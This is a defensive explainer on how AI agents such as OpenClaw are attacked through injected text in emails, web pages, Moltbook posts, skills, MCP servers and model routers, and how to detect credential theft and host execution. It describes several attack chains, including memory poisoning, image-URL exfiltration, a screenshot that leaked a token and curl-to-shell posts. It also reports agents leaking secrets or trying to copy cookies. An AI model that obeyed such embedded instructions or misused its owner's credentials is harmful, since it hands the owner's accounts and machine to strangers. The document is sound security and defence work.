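# Credential harvesting and host-execution attacks on AI agents: how they work and how to detect them

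## What an agent can reach and how outside text comes to steer it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads the result of one action, chooses the next, and continues until it has an answer or has finished the task. Most agents hold credentials, secrets that grant access, such as passwords, API keys, access tokens, private keys and the session cookies that keep a browser logged in to a site. Many can also run commands on a computer. Attackers exploit both by writing text that the agent will read. In credential harvesting, the attacker gets the agent to reveal, send or misuse credentials it can reach. In a host-execution attack, the attacker gets the agent to run commands or code the attacker has chosen on the agent's host, which may be a laptop, a container or a build machine.

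Neither attack requires a patchable flaw in the agent's code. The agent follows written instructions, as it was designed to, but the instructions come from an attacker. Recognising such an attack therefore starts with knowing how text reaches the agent and what the agent could do if some of that text were hostile.

OpenClaw is a good example of both what an agent can reach and how outside text can steer it. It is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar channels. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, date its public release to November 2025 and report more than 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. It runs continuously, keeps a memory between conversations and can use the computer much as its owner can. Its developers document the internals in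 some detail.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the owner of an AI assistant asks it to check whether the plumber has written back and, if so, to add the visit to the calendar. The model only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model outputs, and enforces permissions.

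The harness first assembles one long text, which opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation. OpenClaw builds a new system prompt for every run, and OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists its parts: guidance on tools, a short safety reminder, a list of available skills, the working directory, the time zone, and some facts about the host. The harness also copies in several files from the agent's workspace folder. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* gives the current set: AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for the persona and its boundaries, IDENTITY.md for the agent's name and style, USER.md for a profile of the owner, and MEMORY.md for long-term memory. All of them are plain text, and Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that they affect the agent's behaviour without passing through a compilation step or schema, so anyone who edits a file changes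 how the agent behaves.

The rest of the package is the conversation so far, the owner's new message and the tool descriptions. These descriptions can be long. In a sample printout that OpenClaw's developers ship with the software, the machine-readable description of the browser tool is 9,812 characters and that of the shell tool is 6,240.

The harness sends all this to the model. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model returns either a reply in words or a request for a tool call. In this case, it requests a search of the inbox for the plumber. The harness checks that its rules allow the call and runs it with the mail login that the owner supplied. It then appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which again returns a reply or a request. The model may next request the calendar tool, receive a confirmation,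 and end the turn with a reply to the owner.

Until the harness appended the search result, every word in the text had come from the software's developers or the owner, assuming nobody had tampered with the memory file or the tools. The result added an outsider's sentences to the same sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) as the owner's request. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes everything as getting "glued together". If the email ends with a request to forward last month's bank statements, nothing in the sequence itself forces the model to treat that request differently from the owner's question, because training has taught the model to act on instructions without giving it a reliable way to tell whose they are. The model may ignore the request, or it may output the tool call, which the harness will receive as a well-formed request from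 its own model. Willison adds that models do not behave identically from run to run, so one failed attempt is weak evidence about the next.

Harnesses try to mark which text comes from outside. OpenClaw puts boundary markers and a source label around such text, and strips out character strings that some self-hosted models would otherwise read as the start of a new speaker's turn. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains both measures. The label preserves provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and who could have written it. But the label is itself text, so it works only if the model reads and respects it. The safety reminder in the system prompt has the same limitation. The developers call it advisory and direct operators who want hard enforcement to tool policy, command approval, lists of permitted senders and sandboxing, which means running commands in a sealed-off environment.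 A harness can refuse to run a tool call, whereas a warning in the prompt can only make the model less likely to request one.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He complains that many people now also use the term for jailbreaking, where a user coaxes a model into producing something its maker forbids. Developers who take injection to mean jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, because a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor doesn't concern them, and so they overlook the risk that an agent could mail out their own customers' data.

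Injection is direct when the attacker addresses the agent, for example by messaging it on Telegram, and indirect when the instructions are in material the agent reads for some other purpose. Wang and colleagues list web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs as carriers of indirect injection. The two kinds need different defenses. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most OpenClaw chat channels by default answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. This stops most direct attempts by strangers, but it doesn't protect the agent from instructions in a web page it reads.

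In group chats, only permitted senders can trigger an OpenClaw agent, but by default the agent also receives quoted replies and thread history from everyone else. A stranger who cannot trigger the agent can therefore post a message and wait for a permitted member to quote it. Checking who sent the triggering message would not detect this.

The agent's principals are the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow, which in the example means the owner. An agent that serves someone else instead is a confused deputy, an older security term for a program with legitimate rights that someone without those rights induces to use them. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to the system's billing file because it has to record charges. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing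 records. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places confused-deputy attacks among the threats that appear once an agent can use tools. Whoever wrote the plumber's email has no right to read the owner's bank statements, but the agent does. If the email induces the agent to fetch them, the mail server receives a valid login from the usual machine and a request for messages the account may open, so no access check fails. The server's log will look normal, apart perhaps from which messages the agent opened and when.

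OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message a tool-using agent shares the authority its owner gave it, and that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". OpenClaw's developers take no action on bug reports that show injected text steering the agent unless the reporter also bypassed an authentication, policy or sandbox control. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since the software behaved as specified, but it doesn't help an owner whose keys were stolen. It also means that a count of an agent's published vulnerabilities will leave out many of the attacks on it.

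### What an attacker needs

Willison argues that data theft requires three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and external communication lets the agent exfiltrate the private data, meaning send it somewhere the attacker can read it. An agent that lacks any one of the three cannot complete the theft, though it may still misbehave.

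Owners easily underestimate how many ways an agent can send data out. It can send an email, make a web request whose address contains the data, load an image from a server the attacker controls, or show the user a link to click. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such holes by blocking the route out, but an owner who combines tools from several makers has no vendor to do that. Sometimes a single tool is enough for an attack. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues (which an attacker may have filed), access private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it found there.

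Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a complete attack chain that PromptArmor, a security firm, demonstrated against Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent. A web page presented as an integration guide carried instructions in one-pixel type. Reading such guides is a routine task for coding agents. The Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then used a browser sub-agent to send them to a malicious site.

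The trifecta describes data theft, but some attacks on credentials do not require all three of its elements. An attacker who wants the agent to use a key, perhaps to delete a repository or change an account setting, does not need to see the key or extract any data.

Host execution needs only untrusted content and a tool that runs commands. The command itself does the harm, for example by deleting files, installing a program or changing a setting, so the attacker doesn't need to get any information back. Commands run through a shell, the program through which people type commands to an operating system, can also read any file that the agent's user account can read, and can open network connections unless something on the host blocks them. An agent that reads web pages and has a shell therefore usually has the whole trifecta, even without a mail tool. Disabling other tools that look dangerous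 achieves little while the shell remains. In *Exec tool*, OpenClaw's developers warn that disabling the file-writing tools does not make the shell read-only, because commands can still create, edit and delete files.

The damage an injected command can do depends on where it runs. OpenAI offers a tool that lets models run commands on the developer's own machine or in a container that OpenAI manages. In *Shell*, OpenAI tells developers to always sandbox execution and to log what the tool does. In an empty container without a network connection, an injected command can do little more than spoil the work in progress. On a laptop, the same command can reach the owner's files. OpenClaw ships with sandboxing off, and its shell tool runs commands on the gateway host, the machine where the harness runs, without asking for approval. The developers describe this as an intentional choice for an assistant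 with one trusted operator. That choice assumes that the operator's words steer the agent, but indirect injection lets outside text steer it too.

### Skills and MCP servers

Add-ons give an agent new powers and new text at the same time. One kind of add-on, a skill, is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts. Wang and colleagues describe its usual contents as metadata that the agent uses to find the skill, natural-language instructions with example code, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. OpenClaw puts only each skill's name, description and file location into the system prompt. When a task seems to match, the model opens the skill's main file with the ordinary file-reading tool, which adds the skill author's instructions to the model's context as directions for the task. Because skills are meant to contain instructions, a detector cannot flag one merely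 for containing them. OpenClaw can also pick up changes to a skill file in the middle of a session, so reviewing a skill only at installation is not enough. Its developers advise owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can modify them.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The server's author writes the descriptions that the model reads before it picks a tool, and the server supplies the results. Either can carry injected instructions, and those in a description can steer the model even if it never calls the tool. Willison objects that the protocol encourages users to mix tools from different sources, so a user can assemble the trifecta from parts that looked harmless individually.

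### Taking the inventory

Before judging a suspicious piece of text, a defender needs to know what it could have made the agent do. A three-column sheet is enough to record this.

The first column lists credentials and where each is stored. Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Other keys are in configuration files. A keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store, may be readable by programs that run while the owner is logged in, depending on its settings. On a rented cloud machine, software can get temporary credentials from a metadata service that answers only requests from that machine, so an agent may be able to obtain a key that isn't stored in any file. An agent that controls a logged-in browser acts as the user on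 every open account without needing a password. The column should include whatever the agent's process could read, even if the owner didn't mean to give it access.

The second column lists what the agent can do: run shell commands, write files, install software, access the network and send messages. It should record what each tool permits, whatever its name suggests. The third column lists the agent's inputs and who could have written each one. Inputs include emails and web pages, as well as repositories and tool descriptions, which are easier to forget.

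For an OpenClaw assistant that runs on its owner's computer and has mail and web access, the sheet looks roughly like this. Each column is a separate list, so items in the same row aren't necessarily related.

| Credentials and where they lie | Powers | Inputs that outsiders can write |
|---|---|---|
| Logins for WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack: credential files, configuration, environment variables | Shell commands on the host, without approval by default | Emails and their attachments |
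| Keys for model providers: a database for each agent | Reading and writing files, including the agent's own identity and memory files | Web pages and search results |
| Access tokens for MCP servers: a shared state database | Installing software and skills | Direct messages from approved senders; quoted messages from anyone in a group |
| The gateway's own access token: the main configuration file | Web requests and control of a browser | Code repositories, pasted logs |
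| Secrets that passed through a chat: session transcripts | Messages to any connected channel | Skills and their updates |
| Cookies in any browser profile the agent uses | Creating scheduled jobs | Tool descriptions and results from MCP servers |
| The system keychain; on a cloud machine, the metadata service | Messages to other agents on the same gateway | Posts on sites such as Moltbook, a social network for agents |

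Most of the first column comes from OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, where the developers advise owners to assume that anything in the agent's state folder may contain secrets. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* criticised the project for keeping tokens and keys in unencrypted JSON files and recommended the operating system's keychain. OpenClaw has since moved the model providers' keys into a database. File permissions and disk encryption protect these stores against a thief or another user of the same computer, but they do very little against an injected command on the gateway host, because the command runs under an account that must be able to read the stores. OpenClaw automatically redacts its logs and transcripts, but the developers still warn that transcripts can include pasted secrets, file contents and command output.

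An assistant of this type is harder to reason about than a chatbot because it has memory and runs on a schedule. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the standard setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. Earlier versions read their checklist from a workspace file, which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* identifies as HEARTBEAT.md. Older guides still mention that file, but the current software no longer reads it at run time. Instead, each job can have a scratch note, which the agent may rewrite during a run and which becomes part of the next run's prompt.

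The agent's output thus becomes its later input. If the sender of a hostile email persuades the agent to save a "preference" in MEMORY.md, the harness will load that line at the start of later sessions alongside the owner's real preferences. Unless the agent recorded the source, nothing will show that the line came from a stranger's email. Wang and colleagues call this persistent memory rule injection. Similarly, jobs created with the scheduling tool keep running after the conversation that created them has ended. Someone investigating a strange command may therefore find its cause in a different conversation, possibly a much older one.

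In the last step, the defender checks whether each input's text can reach the model in a session that has a shell, and whether anything in that session can read a secret and use it or send it out.

| Outsider's input | Path to a secret | Path to the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Email, web page or search result | Joins the text as a tool result; the model reads a credential file and sends the contents out in a message or web request | Joins the text as a tool result; the model calls the shell |
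| Group message from an unapproved sender | Enters as quoted text when an approved member calls on the agent, then continues as for an email | Same entry, then a shell call |
| Skill | Its instructions request a key as a supposed setup step, or a bundled script reads one | The agent runs the bundled script as part of the job |
| MCP server | A tool description requests a secret as an argument, so the call itself carries the secret out | A description or result directs the model to the shell tool |
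| Code repository | Files that the agent reads contain instructions | Installation or test scripts run their author's code during normal work, with no need to persuade the model |
| Memory file, scratch note or scheduled job that hostile text has altered | The instruction returns in a later session and the model reads the secret then | The instruction returns during a scheduled run, when the owner may be asleep |

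One way to separate untrusted text from an agent's shell and secrets is to have another agent, with access to neither, read the text and pass a summary to the main agent. OpenClaw's developers recommend this, though outsiders can still influence the summary. They also warn that agents on one gateway can message each other by default, and that any agent running outside a sandbox with its session tools enabled can read the other agents' conversations. Until the owner restricts which agents can message each other, a mail-reading agent without a shell can still reach one through another agent, so the inventory has to cover the whole installation.

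## Recognising attempts to obtain an agent's credentials

Attackers can sell the credentials an agent holds. In September 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group published a new edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, its series on adversaries' misuse of AI. According to SecurityBrief US, it reported that underground demand for credentials to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin had risen sharply, and that average marketplace prices had more than doubled during the year. Techzine connects this trade with an earlier campaign of LLMjacking, in which thieves resell stolen model access and the victim is billed for the buyer's use. Sellers in that campaign charged 40 to 60 percent less than the retail price.

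Some thieves use stolen keys themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys to run a campaign against several victims. Credentials unrelated to AI can also give attackers access to models. SecurityBrief US, citing Google's report, describes an intrusion in which the attacker used an exposed GitHub token to enter a victim's cloud environment and then switched on enterprise AI services there.

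Attackers can steal an agent's credentials without manipulating the agent. Infostealers, malware that collects saved secrets from a computer, used to focus on browser profiles, but some now read the configuration files of coding assistants. These files may contain API keys in plain text, along with the settings that control where model traffic goes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a group Google tracks as UNC6780 collects credentials to AI tools and sells them to other criminals, and that malware called Dustmaker hides files in the assistants' project folders, where developers are unlikely to notice them. A stolen key is weak evidence of prompt injection, since malware may have read it from a configuration file.

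The same report also covers attacks *by* agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who, after breaking into an organisation's cloud, built an automated framework from a coding chatbot and written playbooks, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agent was working for the intruder who set it up, so nobody had to trick it, and screening its inputs for injected text would have found nothing. Such cases should be counted as attackers' use of AI and left out of estimates of how often hostile text tricks agents.

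Attempts to harvest credentials through an agent fall into six classes, based on what the attacker wants the agent to do. A single attack can combine several classes.

### Asking outright

The simplest way to try to obtain an agent's credentials is to ask for them. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reproduces one such request from the posts it collected on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The post's title is about a human who shares API keys all the time, and in the body the writer asks other agents for some of their secret API keys.

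An agent that checks the site on a schedule receives this post as a tool result. The agent's owner sent it there to read and reply, so replying is normal behaviour. If the agent's keys are in its context or in a file it can open, the model may include one in its reply, which the harness then publishes. The post is evidence of an attempt, but 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent disclosed a key.

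Agents have complied with requests for credentials in controlled tests. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports experiments that the identity company Okta ran on OpenClaw agents with various underlying models. In one, the testers asked for a test Gmail account's refresh token, a long-lived secret that a program can use to keep obtaining new access tokens. The agent posted the token in Telegram, then immediately warned that it was exposed and that the user should revoke it. The warning was correct, but anyone with access to the chat could already read the token. To prevent such a leak, a model has to recognise the danger before it sends the message.

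In another of Okta's tests, an agent disclosed credentials that nobody had asked for. The testers built a website for a fictitious pie business and told the agent to fill in its inquiry form. The agent put its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, into the email field. It was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model designed to work without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream models. The case is still useful to anyone building a detector, because it shows that an agent can leak credentials to a page that contains no hostile wording.

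These attacks leave their trace in the agent's outgoing text, where the secret itself appears in a reply, a message or a form field. It is often recognisable because many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix. Mentions of API keys in incoming text are a much weaker sign, because security incidents and malicious skills are among the most discussed subjects on Moltbook, and most people who write about stolen keys aren't trying to steal them.

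Legitimate work can also involve a request for a credential. When Okta's testers told OpenClaw to set up a scheduled job on the social network X, it asked the user for the login details in the Telegram chat. This is bad practice because Telegram bot chats are not end-to-end encrypted, but it isn't harvesting. A setup request like this one asks the owner to give the agent a credential, whereas a harvesting attempt tries to get the agent to give one to somebody else.

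### Building false trust over time

In their main experiment, Kirk and Daly assumed that an owner had given OpenClaw full access to a computer, including Apple's Keychain, and usually controlled the agent through Telegram. They also assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The testers, playing the intruder, expected the agent to resist a direct request, because models usually refuse to copy and send secrets. So they asked it to retrieve an OAuth token (a secret that lets a program act on an account without the password) but not to show it in Telegram, since that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the refresh token in a terminal window on the owner's computer. At this point the intruder, who could see only the chat, did not have the token.

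The testers then reset the agent, which wiped the conversation. Its long-term memory held nothing about the episode either, because the agent had not been running for long. They told the restarted agent to take a screenshot of the desktop and post it in Telegram. The agent posted the screenshot, which showed the token.

The agent had guarded only the text of its Telegram messages. It treated the terminal as safe because a remote user can't see it, but the screenshot tool could send anything on the screen to the chat. A filter that searched outgoing messages for strings shaped like tokens would also have missed the secret, because it was in an image. It is safer to intervene earlier, at the retrieval from the Keychain, because keeping a secret out of one message achieves little once it is visible anywhere on a machine that the agent can photograph, read or copy from.

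Kirk and Daly found that agents built on Claude often became suspicious after repeated attempts to get past a limit, and stayed cautious as the chat continued. In one exchange, the agent acknowledged that it held live credentials and refused to provide code that would have exposed them. But a reset erases any caution that exists only in the conversation. Someone who controls the channel can therefore start again with a fresh agent, and can also alter or delete the memory files that might have preserved a warning.

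In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk said that an attacker who wants to trick an agent has to work "long and slow". This means each attack takes more effort, but it also makes attacks harder to detect for systems that judge one message at a time. A request to display a token locally, a reset and a request for a screenshot all have innocent uses and are suspicious only in sequence.

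In a related test, the testers prompted an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. The agent could retrieve a Wi-Fi password and relay it through a Telegram bot because the owner had previously chosen "always allow" for certain Keychain items. The owner had made that choice for convenience, but it removed the operating system's approval prompt, which would have been a check outside the model.

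Refusals are not a dependable signal either. One of Okta's agents became so cautious that it refused to explain how a session token was stored, then agreed to when reminded that the storage method was public. An alarm that counts refusals would go off during conversations like that one, but would not have gone off during the screenshot experiment.

Because the attacker writes from the owner's account, sender checks pass and a provenance label would show the owner as the source. The attack leaves traces in the agent's actions. The agent reads a Keychain item that no current task needs, restarts soon afterwards, and uploads an image of the desktop. Telegram's list of logged-in devices may also show the takeover.

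### Using the credential without revealing it

Some attackers try to make an agent use its key for them, without learning the key themselves. 10a Labs reproduces a Moltbook post with an urgent title telling agents to execute three upvotes immediately. The post contains a ready-made web request that casts an upvote and authenticates with the reading agent's own Moltbook key.

If the agent obeys, it passes the request to its shell. The request refers to the key by the name of an environment variable, and the shell fills in the value. The secret doesn't need to be in the model's context, and the model's output contains only the variable's name, so a scanner finds no leaked secret there. The key is then sent to Moltbook, the one site that is supposed to receive it, so a check on the destination also passes.

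10a Labs classifies this post as credential theft. That label fits the harm but can mislead an investigator, because no secret has leaked. The agent is a confused deputy. The attack can work because upvoting is normal for agents on the site and seems to have no downside. On 31 January 2026, two accounts, probably run by one operator, flooded Moltbook with friendly greetings that contained a fake system block calling for upvotes and follows.

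An upvote gains the attacker little, but the same kind of request could get an agent to start expensive machines with a cloud key. Replacing the key doesn't stop the attack, because the new key will be in the same variable when the next post arrives.

The best evidence is an entry in the service's activity log showing an authenticated action at a time when the owner had requested nothing like it. On the host, the sign is an authenticated request sent shortly after the agent read outside text containing instructions to send it. A platform operator can also see many accounts taking the same action within minutes of the same post, which no single owner can see.

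### Redirecting model traffic

Another post in the 10a Labs collection offers a free interface to Claude Opus 4.5 as a gift to all AI agents. It supplies a web address for model calls and a dummy key. An agent that copies these into its settings will send all its model traffic through a stranger's server.

Such a server is a model router. Many routers are legitimate, and developers use them to reach several providers through one address, manage keys centrally and spread load. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how they work. The client sends its request with a credential the router issued. The router authenticates the client, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request and relays the response. It has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so during each request it holds the prompt, the response and every tool's input and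 output in plain text.

If the agent has opened a file of passwords, the router receives them with the next model call. If the owner changes the address but leaves a real provider key in the settings, the router may receive that key too. The router's operator can also alter the model's responses. No provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026, *Your Agent Is Mine*), so the harness can't verify that a tool call is the one the model produced. If the operator inserts a tool call, the attack moves from credential harvesting to host execution.

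Liu and colleagues measured how often routers misbehave. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They exposed decoy credentials to the routers. A decoy credential is a fake secret with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alarm.

| Behaviour observed | Routers, of 428 |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into responses | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
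| Used triggers that adapt in order to evade detection | 2 |
| Touched the researchers' decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a private key the researchers owned | 1 |

About 4 percent of the routers abused a secret that passed through them, counting the cryptocurrency theft, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) does. The sample came from resale shops and free lists, so the figure shouldn't be applied to established commercial gateways. For routers from those sources, it is more likely to be too low than too high, because a decoy exposes a thief only if the secret is used. An operator who stored keys for later, or sold them to a cautious buyer, would have looked honest during the test. Only one of the 28 paid routers was bad, which is too few to show whether paying makes users safer. Help Net Security's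 *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* quotes the researchers' summary that this is "not a purely hypothetical threat".

A router can expose its customers' secrets without its operator intending it, if it quietly resells access from a leaked key or forwards traffic to a weakly protected peer. Liu and colleagues also deliberately exposed an OpenAI key and set up weakly configured decoys to see who would use them. The leaked key was used for 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens and appeared in more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The weak decoys drew 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions, and 401 sessions were already running in an autonomous mode. The routing software is also a target. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a common routing package, which harvested credentials and wallets from the machines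 that installed them.

The change of address leaves a trace in the configuration file, and afterwards in connections to a server that isn't the chosen provider's. Later thefts leave no further sign on the agent's host, because they happen on the router while the agent makes what look like normal model calls. Liu and colleagues tested three client-side defences: a gate that blocks any tool call its policy doesn't allow, a screen for anomalous responses, and an append-only log of the traffic. The log can't prevent the router from reading a secret, but it can later show which secrets the router saw.

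### Leaking through permitted outputs

An agent that refuses to send a password to a stranger may still load an image from the stranger's server. If the image's URL contains a private value, the stranger can read that value in the server's log, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. The request may happen in the background as an embedded image loads, and the visible conversation can look harmless.

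Willison (2023) described this route in ChatGPT, where injected text could make the model embed an image whose address contained encoded data. He also reported OpenAI's first countermeasure, which checked whether an image was safe before the page displayed it. PromptArmor found a similar route in Telegram and Slack, where link previews make the same kind of request as a click, so data can leave as soon as the agent posts its reply. The firm listed OpenClaw on Telegram as exposed by default.

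Radware's *ZombieAgent* is a fuller example. The security company attacked ChatGPT through its connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. The attacker emails the victim hidden instructions, perhaps in white text on a white background. The attack starts when the user asks ChatGPT for help with the inbox. ChatGPT reads the email, follows the instructions, finds the data the attacker wants and leaks it through web requests. In a second version, the instructions arrive in a file that the user shares with ChatGPT.

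OpenAI had already restricted which links ChatGPT could open and how it could combine memory with connectors, but Radware found a way around these restrictions. Radware also showed that a single shared file could plant rules in ChatGPT's memory, after which the leak recurred in new conversations. In another variant, the attacker collected addresses from the inbox and emailed the same instructions to each one.

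Radware's demonstrations concerned personal and sensitive data in general, not just credentials. The same route would work for stealing password-reset links and one-time codes from an inbox, or any keys in a connected code repository.

Radware reported the ZombieAgent flaw on 26 September 2025. The intermediary that handles OpenAI's bug reports reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. In January 2026 OpenAI described a general safeguard against leaks of this type, without mentioning Radware. Before an agent fetches an address automatically, the system checks whether an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If the crawler has not found the address, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning.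 OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites, partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI later said that it applies the same mechanism, called Safe Url, to navigation in its Atlas browser.

The safeguard covers leaks through the address. OpenAI does not claim that it makes a page's contents trustworthy. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by the independent researcher behind Embrace The Red, adds that it helps only where OpenAI's developers remember to use it. Checking links also does not prevent leaks through public comments. If an agent writes a secret into a public comment on a code repository, the attacker can read it by visiting the page.

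Theft through an assistant on the owner's machine shows up as an outgoing request with an unusual address, or a burst of requests to one unfamiliar site. ZombieAgent's requests left from OpenAI's servers, so they never crossed the victim's own network, and Radware (2026) describes the theft as invisible to the affected organisation. The only evidence on the victim's side was the hostile email or file and, in the persistent version, the rules in ChatGPT's memory, none of which would appear in firewall logs.

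### Browser agents and logged-in sessions

A browser agent works with the user's logged-in sessions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that the more such an agent can do for its user, the more valuable a target it becomes.

In June 2026 the browser-security company LayerX published a test of six such products: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude plugin for Chrome. In the test, the user visited a page that contained a puzzle and asked the agent to solve it. The page presented the task as a game, and the last step sent the agent to a GitHub repository that the user was logged in to. All six agents copied login credentials from a file there and included them in their answers.

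The attacker's page itself could not have read the repository, because browsers stop one page from using the user's session to read another site's contents. The agent, however, is designed to work across sites, and much of its usefulness comes from copying text between them. It moved the credentials from one site to another, which the browser would have stopped the page's own code from doing.

LayerX demonstrated the attack but doesn't say how many times it tried each product, so its result doesn't provide a success rate. It used a controlled repository with the credentials in a plain-text file. Its reports to the vendors date from October 2025 for five products and January 2026 for the Claude plugin, so some of the products may have changed by the time of publication. LayerX lists OpenAI's product as fixed and says that Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting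 on it, and the other three companies did not respond.

Okta's testers asked an agent to search X on a computer that was logged in to a test account. The agent opened a separate browser profile, which had no session cookie and so no access to the account. When the testers suggested copying the cookies from the logged-in profile, the agent agreed and tried, but technical problems stopped it. If the copy had succeeded, X would have received a valid session without a new login, so an alert for unfamiliar logins might not have fired.

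GitHub's records of a theft like LayerX's would show the owner's account viewing the owner's file from the usual browser. The browser's history is more informative because it shows a visit to an unfamiliar site, then a private page, then a return to the first site, where the agent submits text. Cookie theft leaves a different trace on the host, because a program other than the browser has to read the browser's cookie store.

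LayerX recommends that vendors require the user's confirmation before an agent reads data from a logged-in site, and let users limit which sites a task may access. A confirmation prompt would have interrupted LayerX's own attack when a puzzle suddenly required access to a private repository, provided the user read the prompt. In explaining its link check, OpenAI warns that frequent prompts train people to click through them. A limit on sites avoids that problem because the user sets it before the agent has read anything an attacker wrote.

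## Recognising attempts to run commands on the agent's host

Attempts to run an attacker's commands on an agent's host fall into six classes, based on what triggers the code: the model, whoever installs an add-on, the steps of an ordinary task, an approval rule, a faulty harness or a project's configuration file. Screening text for hostile instructions can help when the model is the trigger, but not when an editor starts a program before the model has read anything.

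### The agent is persuaded

One of the Moltbook posts in *When Agents Talk* invites other agents to help build a "hospital gateway". To join, an agent runs a single command that downloads a script from a bare IP address and passes it straight to the shell. The attacker controls the server and can change the script at any time, so someone who downloads it later to inspect it may get a different script from the one an agent ran.

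With OpenClaw's default settings, the only check is the model's judgement. If the model requests the command, the shell runs the script as it arrives from the network, so the host may not keep a copy. The transcript will show the tool call shortly after the post, and network records will show a connection to an address the agent had no earlier reason to contact. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents ran the command.

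Other posts in the collection try to get agents to install something. A guide to becoming a "MoltGov citizen" starts with a package that 10a Labs describes as malware. The package joins the host to a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control, and steals API keys. Another post tells agents to download an instruction file into their skills folder, which would make its text available in later sessions.

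Moltbook distributes its own instructions in a similar way. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, reproduces the prompt that Moltbook's agents run every few hours to check for a new version of Moltbook's skill and, if there is one, replace the old files with it. Snyk points out that this would let Moltbook's operator hijack the platform's entire user base, which it puts at 1.5 million.

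Moltbook's prompt and the hospital post both contain instructions for an agent to fetch something from a server and act on it. They differ in who runs the server and whether the agent's owner chose to rely on it. A detector that uses only the wording would have trouble telling them apart.

### The agent installs a malicious skill

In this class of attack, the attacker puts commands in a skill that the owner or the agent installs for its advertised function. The attacker controls the whole package and can make most of it useful.

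Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw skills, and found 341 malicious ones. *SkillSieve* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign called ClawHavoc, which Koi disclosed on 1 February 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a second team had by 5 February attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. The malicious skills installed infostealers for macOS and Windows that took AI providers' keys, SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines), browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

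The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings. Publishing required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Because accounts were not linked to verified identities, there was no way to distinguish the twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers in advance.

Many malicious skills present the attacker's program as something the skill needs. Snyk describes installation instructions that ask the agent to install software from a linked outside site. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 34 of 82 confirmed malicious skills were installers of this general type, which run code with the installing user's permissions. Other malicious skills contain disguised commands that send the user's data away, or tell the agent to switch off security measures, with no obvious benefit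 to the skill's author.

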